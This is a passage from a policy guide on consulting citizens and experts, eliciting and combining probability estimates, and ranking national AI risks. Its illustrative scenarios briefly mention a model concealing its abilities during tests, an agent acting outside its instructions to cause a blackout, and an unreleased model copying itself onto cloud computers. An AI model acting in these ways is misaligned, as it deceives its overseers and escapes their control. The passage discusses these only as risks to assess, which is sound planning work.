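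These views affect what counts as a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe partly as a failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Most people would probably disagree, but they could easily miss this value judgement in a phrase such as "loss of humanity's potential". Cremer and Kemp add that in one survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second view.

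Ordinary government thresholds contain such judgements too. A rule that includes any harm reaching 200 deaths or £1 billion treats one death as equivalent to £5 million, and statistics can't show whether that is right.

Cremer and Kemp also worry that a government that expects extinction could use the threat to justify mass surveillance or emergency powers, which might themselves do great harm. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers had more deaths, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is a correlation, and natural disasters are very unlike an AI catastrophe. Someone should still ask whether a remedy is worse than the risk, and the people who would live under it have a strong claim to be consulted. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations.

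They also make the bolder claim that diverse groups reach more accurate answers than groups of similar experts, citing mathematical models. This is the weakest part of their case when the question is technical. Combining many opinions improves accuracy if people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but it helps much less if they make the same one. People whose idea of rogue AI comes from the same films may all look for a hostile robot and overlook an agent that copies a password to finish a harmless task. A lay panel also has no good way to estimate how often a model conceals its abilities during tests.

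Experts' numerical estimates deserve suspicion too. Cremer and Kemp cite a well-known estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which journalists repeatedly misreported as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that the method behind the estimate justifies the scientific authority the public gives to numbers.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures to protect, though they admit that risk analysis will always involve some values. This suggests that experts should estimate how likely and how severe a risk is, and the public should weigh whether it is worth taking. Cremer and Kemp would also recruit a wider range of people as experts.

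### Do the public and experts divide the work well?

The British government tried something close to this division, though on a milder subject, when it paid the research company Ipsos to study the AI skills people will need over the next ten years. It published the results in January 2026. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026) describe the expert half in the Delphi volume of *AI Skills for Life and Work*. In February 2024 they began hour-long interviews with 22 specialists from organisations that included technology companies, trade unions and drug firms. They drew up a list of issues, then surveyed the experts on how urgently each needed government action and how likely various developments were.

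For the other half, Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) recruited 45 members of the public, who met online in five workshops over four weeks. Each participant spent about 13.5 hours on the subject. Specialists gave presentations, and participants could question what the organisers had included or left out. In the last session, participants chose which measures to fund from an imaginary budget.

The experts thought public understanding of AI was low, while most participants found AI easy to use and expected to need no extra skills within ten years. Seaman and colleagues suggest that different meanings of "skills" explain some of this disagreement. Participants mostly meant getting the result they wanted from a product, whereas the wider project also included judging risks and protecting privacy. In a national survey for the same project, only 21% of people were confident about using AI in daily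 life, so a team that had consulted only the 45 participants would have had a much more optimistic picture.

Participants knew little about where AI was in use, and some doubted that predictive text counted as AI, but they were much clearer about their values. They wanted a person to be able to switch a system off, to know when they were dealing with AI, and to have a choice about using it. Some wanted assurance that robots would not take control of humankind. This fits the proposed division of labour fairly well, since participants had useful views on acceptable uses but little basis for technical estimates. However, the study was about skills, and people may find it harder to deliberate about a catastrophe.

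The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a much larger exercise on risk itself, which the organisation ran with OpenAI in June 2023. A thousand Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, saw pairs of statements about making AI safe and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the final 136 statements, including all of the top five, and the organisers wrote the rest. The top-ranked statement was that people should understand AI fully, and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern.

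The organisers hoped to learn which risks to design tests for, but participants cared more about how AI would be controlled. On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher than those about any specific kind of risk. Misuse scored highest among the risks. A closed questionnaire listing only risks would have missed the main finding, so a government should let people write their own answers even when it thinks it already knows the likely ones.

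Choosing between pairs favours statements that nobody opposes. For example, the claim that AI should help people and not hurt them came fourth. The winning statement contained two ideas, so a vote for it could mean support for either. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." That was reasonable for designing tests, but a national report should keep such answers, because refusing a technology is also a judgement about which risks are tolerable.

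*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey in which Australian researchers asked 933 people directly about their tolerance for AI risk. Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel estimates from expert forecasts that the actual risk is at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's, but does not explain the calculation.

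The ratio depends heavily on how many people a catastrophe kills. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and the lowest forecast Noetel cites is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Cremer and Kemp mention the loss of 10% of humanity, or 800 million people, as one definition of a global catastrophe. A 2% chance of that loss means 16 million expected deaths, or about 215,000 a year, roughly 1,400 times the toll from flying. The ratio would be about 14,000 if everyone died, and about 2 if a million people died, which is the threshold in the Delphi study. The gap between expectations and forecasts is therefore very large for the worst catastrophes and small for the mildest, and a government shouldn't repeat the figure of 4,000 without showing how it was calculated.

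The question of whether AI should be as safe as flying also doesn't involve giving anything up, so Noetel's questions about sacrifices are more informative. Most respondents (80%) would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers are hypothetical, and people might feel differently about a delay that kept a new cancer drug from a relative. But the answers suggest that many people would give up a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster, which ministers could not have learned from expert forecasts.

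A national team could combine public and expert judgement by asking citizens how much risk they would accept before they hear the experts' estimates, so that the estimates don't influence their answer. Suppose a citizens' dialogue considers AI that manages the electricity grid and saves each household £50 a year, and most participants would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a month-long regional blackout. The risk is within that limit if every expert puts the chance below 1 in 10,000, and exceeds it if every expert puts the chance above 1 in 100. If the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, whether the risk is acceptable depends on which experts are right, so ministers know that research to settle the disagreement would be worth funding.

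These roles can't be fully separated. Experts decide which harms to estimate, and citizens can't weigh a harm that nobody has described to them, such as the humiliation of pleading with a machine. Citizens should therefore see the list of harms early enough to add to it. A majority may also readily accept a risk that falls on a minority. If 40 of 45 participants would accept errors in automated asylum decisions, the team should give that result little weight unless some of the 45 have sought asylum. The team should report who would bear each risk alongside how many people would accept it.

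### How consultations fail

Organised campaigns can make a few people look like many. *Disappointing Update on the UK’s International Development Committee Consultation*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, describes an earlier consultation by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which scrutinises British aid spending. Its author reports coordinating around 60 submissions and finding that the top answer the commission listed for each question matched the campaign's main recommendation. Other people may have recommended the same things, so the campaign may not have caused the match. The commission did notice that "around 40 responses showed a degree of coordination", about 20 fewer than the author reports.

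Campaigns that organise replies to a consultation are legitimate, and a charity that helps its members to reply may bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. But a team should not treat the number of replies as evidence for an argument. It should judge a shared argument once, on its merits, and record separately how many people sent it. Campaign replies are also getting harder to spot, because one person can now use AI to write hundreds of differently worded letters in an afternoon.

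Companies can dominate a consultation without organising a campaign, because they pay people to reply. Publishing who responded makes this visible. The UK government's *Annex to Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* breaks down 253 responses into 184 from individuals, 61 from organisations and a few that did not specify. It also discloses that 20 organisations sent an official response while people inside them sent their own. An AI developer with thousands of employees could easily do the same. A team should ask individuals where they work, and show how the main findings would change without the replies from companies and their staff.

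Charities tend to drop out as the work goes on. One with two policy officers may comment on the list of candidates and then have nobody free when the draft appears. It helps to pay small groups for their time, announce dates several months ahead and let people give evidence by telephone. The team should also compare who responded at each stage. If 20 charities commented on the list and only four on the draft, it should ring some of the other 16 before concluding that they are content with the draft.

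Short deadlines make consultation worse. Canada held a short consultation on its AI strategy in October 2025 and used AI to summarise the replies, and civil society groups criticised the process. AI can make a short timetable possible by sorting thousands of replies overnight. But a summary of common themes may omit the only reply that points out a factual error, and the company that made the model may have an interest in the outcome. Officials should read a random sample of replies themselves, compare it with the summary and publish the differences. They should also read in full every reply that the software marks as irrelevant.

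People also stop replying to consultations when nothing seems to come of them. OpenAI promised the Collective Intelligence Project that it would consider and respond to the public's ranking. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, joined a discussion with six participants and agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. Its published response mostly describes work already under way, and doesn't answer the six recommendations one by one or say when it will act on any of them. Participants who read it can't tell what OpenAI changed because of the exercise.

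### A table of comments and responses

A government can avoid this by publishing each substantial comment with its answer. New Zealand's Public Service Commission's *Long-Term Insights Briefing Subject-matter survey and short email submissions* (2024) sets out replies in a table with one column for each question, so readers can see what people wrote. A risk report needs further columns for what the team decided and why. These invented comments concern the entry on gradual displacement:

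| Comment | Sent by | Decision | Reason | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax officials override our system in 3% of cases, not 0.3% | AI company | Accepted | The company supplied its records and an academic checked them | Figure corrected |
| The entry ignores people who cannot appeal online | 14 charities, 9 with shared text | Accepted | Two charities supplied cases | New sentence under "Harm" |
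| Delete the entry, because ministers have always relied on advisers | Trade association | Rejected | Ministers can replace an adviser in a day, but not a system that runs a whole service | None |
| AI should never set a prison sentence | 31 of 45 dialogue participants | Recorded | This is a judgement about policy, which the report does not make | View added, with the number who held it |
| Confidential comment on a security weakness | AI company | Partly accepted | Full details would help an attacker | Weakness described in general terms |

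Every row in the table of comments needs a decision. The team should ban the response "noted", which officials tend to use to avoid agreeing or disagreeing. Comments that arrive informally, such as a call from a company to a minister's office, belong in the table if they lead to a change. The table can leave out the names of victims and whistleblowers. The team should publish it on the same day as the report and send each respondent the number of the row with the reply to their comment.

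## Ranking the risks with expert judgement

After consultation, a team may have 30 candidate risks but room to treat only ten fully, and it will have to choose largely by judgement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 66 sources that estimate the likelihood of global catastrophes, and every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on judgement. A team can improve these judgements through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates, with reasons, from experts.

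### Running an elicitation

The team should start by listing the knowledge needed to judge each risk. To judge whether an AI agent might black out a region, for example, the team needs people who build agents, people who run electricity grids, and at least one specialist who doubts that it could happen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from MIT and Queensland, treated ten raters per risk as the minimum for a stable result.

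The team should also record who declined. Those researchers invited 826 experts by routes they could track, and only 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours on such a survey. To find out whether its panel is unusually worried, the team could ask everyone who declines one short question, such as how concerned they are about AI on a scale of one to ten.

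Each question put to experts needs to specify an event, a place, a level of harm, a period and an assumption about policy. "How likely is loss of control?" specifies none of these. The government could instead ask for the chance that, before the end of 2031, an AI agent acting outside its instructions will cut off electricity to at least a million homes in the country for a day or more, assuming the government takes no new measures. Anyone could then check in 2032 whether this had happened.

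Estimates of slow harms also need a baseline. One participant in the Delphi study asked whether the harm from biased AI meant all the harm it does, or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants a year and its staff used to wrongly reject 9,000, the harm is 10,000 wrongful rejections a year on the first reading and 1,000 on the second.

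A pilot can expose such problems with little effort. Six experts tried the Delphi questionnaire while thinking aloud, and objected that the catastrophic level began at losses of only US$10 billion, which some existing harms exceed every year. The researchers raised the threshold to US$100 billion, but the level below still ended at US$10 billion, so a loss of US$50 billion fits neither level. A team that changes its scale after a pilot should test it again on a few new people.

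Many specialists have never had to express a belief as a number, but Beard and colleagues report that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts. In a typical exercise, people answer 20 factual questions with ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer. Someone whose ranges contain the right answer only 11 times, rather than about 18, learns to make them wider.

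Some experts will refuse to give any number. David Manheim, a risk researcher, met this problem when asking infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, which they doubted could exist. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. These questions produced useful answers and a fair amount of agreement. One specialist still called the disease impossible, but explained that public health services would always respond well enough to prevent it. Others can examine that claim, unlike a flat refusal. The specialists did not want to be quoted because they feared for their reputations, so a government should promise anonymity from the start.

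The experts then make their estimates in private. It helps if they write down their reasons before their numbers, as Mengesha and colleagues did in their own ratings, because people who start with a number tend to look for reasons to defend it. They should also give the lowest and highest figures they find plausible before their best guess. The team shows everyone the anonymised reasons and spread of answers, and invites revisions. Finally, it combines the estimates using a rule it chose before seeing any of them.

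### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol both follow these steps, but they differ in how the experts exchange arguments. In Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s, participants never debate directly. A facilitator circulates their anonymous answers and reasons, asks people with extreme answers to justify them, and has the panel answer again. This continues for two or more rounds. Organisers usually hope the answers will converge.

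IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses the differences, and members defend their figures directly. Each expert then submits a second estimate anonymously, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

Suppose one panellist puts the chance of the blackout at 20% because they believe agents can operate grid switches, and an engineer on the panel knows that agents can't. In an IDEA discussion, the engineer can explain this in a minute and ask whether it changes the estimate. In a Delphi study, the correction may arrive weeks later as one of 50 anonymous comments. But a confident engineer who is wrong can also mislead the whole panel, and Beard and colleagues warn that discussion can drive people towards extremes when they identify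 with opposing camps. This is a danger with AI because many specialists already belong to a camp.

Delphi works better than IDEA for large panels, since 200 people can fill in a questionnaire but are too many for a discussion. A national team could use Delphi for its full list of candidate risks, then hold IDEA discussions in groups of eight to twelve on the few risks the panel disagrees about.

### The MIT and Queensland study

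*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied the Delphi method to the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

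For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

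Of the 18 risks that the panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, these five had the highest average severity, where 1 is negligible and 5 catastrophic:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
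| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI with skills, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the AI's own aims. "Weapons and cyber attacks" covers only deliberate use by people. The two categories overlap because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either.

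The order within the table means little because the intervals overlap and the first three risks have the same average severity. The choice of measure matters more. AI misalignment had roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe but was not in the top five for average severity, while false information was in the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Two risks can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. If an expert thinks one risk is certain to do "substantial" harm (level 3) and another is equally likely to do negligible (1) or catastrophic (5) harm, both average 3. A government that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should rank by the chance of catastrophe.

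Mitigations lowered the average severity rating of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers or states to race, fell by about ten percentage points to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyber attacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The researchers point out that their design can't show whether racing is the easiest of these problems to fix. Large risks have further to fall, and because the questionnaire did not specify any measures, one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a voluntary code.

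The panel also chose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Weapons and cyber attacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had made three choices and these were spread evenly across the 24 risks, each risk would have received 12.5%, about half the top figure. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. The specialists who rated its severity may know that it is milder than it looks, or the severity scale may have missed what worried everyone else. Asking some non-specialists to rate the severity of each risk would help to tell these explanations apart.

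Experts also rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for acting. A national team could use these ratings to decide which departments should help with each entry. It should define consensus more carefully than the study did, because the main text requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median score, while a supplement gives the figure as 50%.

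### What the percentages can bear

The researchers did not ask for a combined probability of catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high one from the 18 risks that each have at least a 10% chance. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same disaster counted under several headings, the chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.

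The percentages are also averages, so they don't show how sharply the panel disagreed about the worst outcomes. The data are public, so a government should calculate the medians and check the spread before quoting the study.

Experts may also have had different harms in mind. The scale put a million deaths and US$100 billion in losses at the same level, although most people would consider the deaths far worse. An expert who found money easiest to estimate may have thought almost only about financial losses. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned against taking its low scores to mean it is unimportant. A national team should check its own scale for similar gaps. If the scale covers only deaths and money, experts will probably underrate the gradual displacement of people from public decisions.

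MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But according to a note in the full study, 10% is a convenient reference level, and small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The number 18 therefore deserves less weight than the broader finding that a large group of specialists sees a serious chance of catastrophe from many sources.

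### The Australian stress test

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI legislation, surveyed 64 experts for its AI Legislation Stress Test, published in August 2025. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the Stress Test's authors, says the survey applied the method of Britain's national risk assessment to five threats. Experts judged how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm (more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs) in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

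They put loss of control at 10–20%. Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, came out at 40–50%, with 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in costs a year if it happened, and was their top priority. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives more of the spread:

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm likely (55% or more) | Experts who expected over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs if it came |
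|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which fail at the task they were given | 71% | not given |
| Unauthorised agents, which pursue something else | 47% | 9% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 54% |

The threats that most experts considered likely were not the ones they considered worst, so any single ranking of the five depends on how it weighs likelihood against severity. The table's 18% for loss of control is the share of experts who thought it likely, and it is close to the panel's estimate of 10–20% only by coincidence.

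A more tempting mistake is to set the stress test beside the Delphi study. One panel put loss of control at 10–20% and the other put misalignment at about 17%, both over five years, so they seem to agree. But they were estimating very different events:

| | Australian stress test | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed to count | more than 9 | more than 1 million |
| Losses needed to count | A$20 million (about US$13 million) | US$100 billion |
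| Where | Australia | anywhere |
| Meaning of "catastrophic" | over 1,000 deaths | over 1 million deaths |

The Delphi study's threshold for "catastrophic" is about 110,000 times higher than the Australian threshold for deaths and nearly 8,000 times higher for money. The Australian threshold would fall in the Delphi study's "substantial" level, two levels below catastrophic. Someone could consistently believe there is a 15% chance of an incident that kills ten Australians and a 0.1% chance of one that kills a million people. The panels may overlap, since Greg Sadler, who led the stress test, is a contributing author of the Delphi study.

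The Strategist compares loss of control with a pandemic in the British assessment, and finds the two similar in likelihood and consequence. The comparison is flawed because British assessors estimate the likelihood of the same reasonable worst case whose impact they score, while the Australian likelihood covers every incident with more than nine deaths. The Australian severity is what experts expected of a typical incident, and their median answer was over 1,000 deaths. If only one such incident in ten were that severe, the chance of an incident with over 1,000 deaths would be 1–2%, which is a British likelihood score of 3, not 4. A team that borrows the British method should ask for the likelihood of each level of harm separately.

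### Combining the estimates

Suppose five experts answer the question about the blackout with 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, and the team has decided to give full treatment to risks of 5% or more. The blackout would get full treatment if the team used the mean (9.8%), but not if it used the median, or middle answer (2%).

A third option is the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, the team converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 40% becomes 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.037. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.037/1.037, or about 3.6%. The same expert answers therefore qualify the risk under the mean but not under the other two rules.

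The rules also respond differently when one expert changes their mind:

| | Original answers | 40% becomes 90% | One 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.8% | 19.8% | 9.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. It is the right rule for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because the overall chance is then the average of the five answers. The geometric mean gives a doubling of the odds the same weight anywhere on the scale, so an answer of 0.01% can offset one of 40%. If any expert says exactly 0%, the result is zero whatever the others say. The median protects against a single eccentric or dishonest expert, but it would stay at 2% even if the person who said 40% were the only one who understood the grid.

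Leaving a serious risk out of a report is usually worse than including one that turns out to be small. This is a reason to select risks using the mean, or a count of experts like the one in the model inclusion rule. The median is safer for a headline figure, provided the spread appears beside it. The team should publish its choice of measure before the first round, along with its other assumptions.

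Multiplying medians can mislead a team about the size of a risk. Suppose three experts put the chance that companies will give AI agents control of the power grid at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of a blackout if they do at 1%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives 0.9%, 10% and 5%, with a median of 5%. The team should multiply each expert's figures before combining the results.

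A government could also give some experts more weight than others, though equal weights are easier to defend in public. Roger Cooke's well-known method scores experts on questions whose answers are known or easy to find out, and gives more weight to those who do well. Beard and colleagues report that this has beaten simple averaging in several studies, but doubt that it suits catastrophes, since nobody has shown that skill at short-term questions carries over to unprecedented events.

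### Specialists or forecasters?

Specialists know how AI systems work and fail, but few have a record of accurate predictions. Some generalists do. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to predict world events. It graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, someone who gave it 70% scores 0.3², or 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.8², or 0.64. According to Beard and colleagues, the best participants, known as superforecasters, beat even subject experts and professional intelligence staff.

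Superforecasters were much less successful on questions more than 12 months ahead, and a national report looks five to 30 years ahead. Brier scores are also a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. On an ordinary question, the difference in score between forecasts of 60% and 70% for an event that happens is about 700 times as large. A superforecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of a catastrophe.

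The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites it as evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In such tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, compared with 21.5% for the highest risk in the Delphi study. Much of this gap must come from definitions, because the tournament counted only catastrophes that kill about 800 million people, while the Delphi study also counted a loss of US$100 billion. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the tournament and Delphi participants answered the same question today.

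Specialists may worry more because they understand the dangers better, or because people who worry about AI become AI risk specialists. The tournament can't show which explanation is right until 2030 at the earliest. There is some reason to distrust low estimates of AI progress, since even the AI Futures Project did not expect the speed-up it inferred in November 2026. But forecasters who underestimated progress may still be right about the risk of catastrophe.

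A government can use both groups. Specialists would describe how the harm could happen and answer questions, and forecasters would read their case and make separate estimates. Both groups should also predict some early signs that the team can check within a year or two, such as whether any grid operator will report an outage caused by an AI agent before the end of 2027. The report should give the two medians side by side without averaging them.

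### Alternatives to a single ranking

Grouping risks into tiers is better than numbering them from 1 to 24, which suggests more precision than any panel can offer. With the 5% threshold above, risks that qualify under all three combination rules would receive full treatment, and risks that qualify under none would go on a watch list. The blackout, which qualifies only under the mean, would go into a contested tier, where entries focus on why the experts disagree. Tiers still need boundaries, so a risk just below one deserves a second look.

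Tiers don't show which risks a government can reduce. Suppose the best available measure against one risk would cut its probability from 20% to 18% for £100 million, while a measure against another would cut its probability from 5% to 2% for £20 million. If the harms are equal, reducing the second risk is the better investment. The Delphi study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. A national team could ask its panel how far known measures would reduce each risk, but should keep the answers separate from the assessment of severity.

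Another approach is to measure how exposed the country is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators: vulnerability (the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse), coping capacity (the means to respond straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (the policies that reduce the danger over years). For cyber attacks, the indicators might be how far the country relies on digital services, how quickly organisations install security updates, and how many specialists it is training. Experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about the likelihood of an attack can still agree on how long hospitals take to install an update.

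When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they found several weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and in the screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They had no standard for how much resilience is enough, and they did not attempt an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether a country does better than others. Some indicators are also weak substitutes for what they represent. One suggestion is to estimate the supply of security professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, but most programmers have no experience of security work such as restoring a hospital's network. Indicators suit chronic risks particularly well because officials can track them every year without estimating a probability. The British team declined to estimate probabilities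 for these risks.

### Planning by capability

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published the most developed alternative to ranking. They argue that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted, so governments should build capabilities that would help in many scenarios. Armed forces and emergency planners already work this way.

Their method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This guards against a lopsided library. When American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards it.

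Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and the capability is shutting those computers down:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it? Yes.
2. Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? No, if no law allows officials to order a shutdown.
3. Would the response fail without it? Yes.
4. How effective would it be, from 1 to 3? Perhaps 3.
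5. How much would it harm others, from 1 to 3? Perhaps 2, because other customers would lose their service.

Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" rule selects capabilities that score at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm to others. The shutdown power meets this rule but fails a stricter one that allows only the lowest harm score. Other rules include only capabilities that would stop the crisis, those without a substitute, or those needed in the very worst scenarios. Ministers can see how their attitude to risk changes the list without asking the experts to redo their ratings.

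In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. When they counted only decisive capabilities, containing a deployed AI system ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few ratings, the results do little more than show how the method works.

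The method is useful for AI because people who can't agree on the likelihood of loss of control may agree that no official has the power to shut down a data centre. But it still requires some judgement of likelihood. If every scenario counts equally, adding five more cyber attack scenarios to the library raises the priority of cyber defence, whether or not such attacks have become more likely. A finance minister choosing between a shutdown team and flood barriers needs some idea of how often each would be useful. The method also suits sudden crises much better than a slow loss of human skill, which has no single moment that calls for a response.

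Capability planning also takes a lot of work. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios means rating 1,820 pairs, which can require up to 9,100 judgements for each complete set of ratings. A government could reduce this work by using elicitation to choose the risks, then applying capability planning only to the acute ones in the top and contested tiers. The results belong in a companion document, separate from the assessment.

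### Showing disagreement

A report should print every estimate, without names, and explain why the experts differ. The explanation matters because similar numbers can rest on different beliefs. In the Delphi study's comments on misalignment, some experts thought a catastrophe unlikely but potentially very rapid, while others thought that current AI systems have no goals of their own and that the whole idea was implausible. Both groups might give a low estimate, but a demonstration that a model was pursuing a hidden goal should change the second group's minds much more than the first's.

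The entry for the invented blackout might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Chance that an AI agent acting outside its instructions cuts off a million homes for a day or more by the end of 2031, with no new measures |
| First estimates | 1%, 1%, 3%, 15%, 40% |
| Final estimates | 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% |
| Combined | Median 2%; mean 9.8% |
| Tier | Contested |
| Why four experts are at 5% or below | Grid operators do not let agents operate switches |
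| Why one expert is at 40% | Maintenance contractors give agents remote access that operators do not know about |
| Evidence that would help | An audit of contractors' remote access |

Printing the estimates from before and after the discussion lets readers see which experts changed their estimates. Here one expert went from 15% to 5%, while another heard the same arguments and stayed at 40%. A facilitator should not press the second expert to compromise, because a figure of 10% given only to reach agreement would hide the remaining disagreement, which is the most useful information in the entry.

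Before the audit, the team should ask each expert how each possible result would change their estimate. If the audit found that contractors have no such access, the expert at 40% might drop to 3%, which would lower the mean to 2.4% and could move the risk to the watch list. If it found that access is common, the other four might rise to 20%, which would move the risk to the top tier. An audit costing a few hundred thousand pounds could then settle a question that another round of estimates would not.

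## Drafting in stages when the scope is too broad

After ranking the risks, the team knows which ones deserve full treatment but may not have time to write about all of them properly. Suppose a full entry takes ten person-weeks, and five people have 13 weeks for drafting, or 65 person-weeks. They can't finish ten full entries, but they could finish five and use most of the remaining 15 person-weeks to write half a page on each of the other 25 candidates.

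### Signs that the scope is too broad

A team that skips this calculation can still tell from its drafts that the scope is too broad. Some chapters will make claims such as "AI could transform education" without a figure, case or source to support them. If nearly every claim in an entry still rests on judgement after an author has worked on it for a month, it is better to cut the entry to a short statement of what nobody knows yet.

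Other entries have plenty of sources but would fit any country. One test is to replace the country's name with another throughout the entry and see whether a reader notices. If not, the entry summarises international research without assessing a national risk. An entry on blackouts caused by AI agents, for example, should include how many of the country's grid operators give contractors' AI agents access to their systems.

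Missed deadlines are harder to interpret, since one late entry may only mean that its author was ill. If half the entries are late, the scope is probably too large. Extending the deadline then makes matters worse, because the finished entries go out of date while the rest are being written.

### Ways to narrow it

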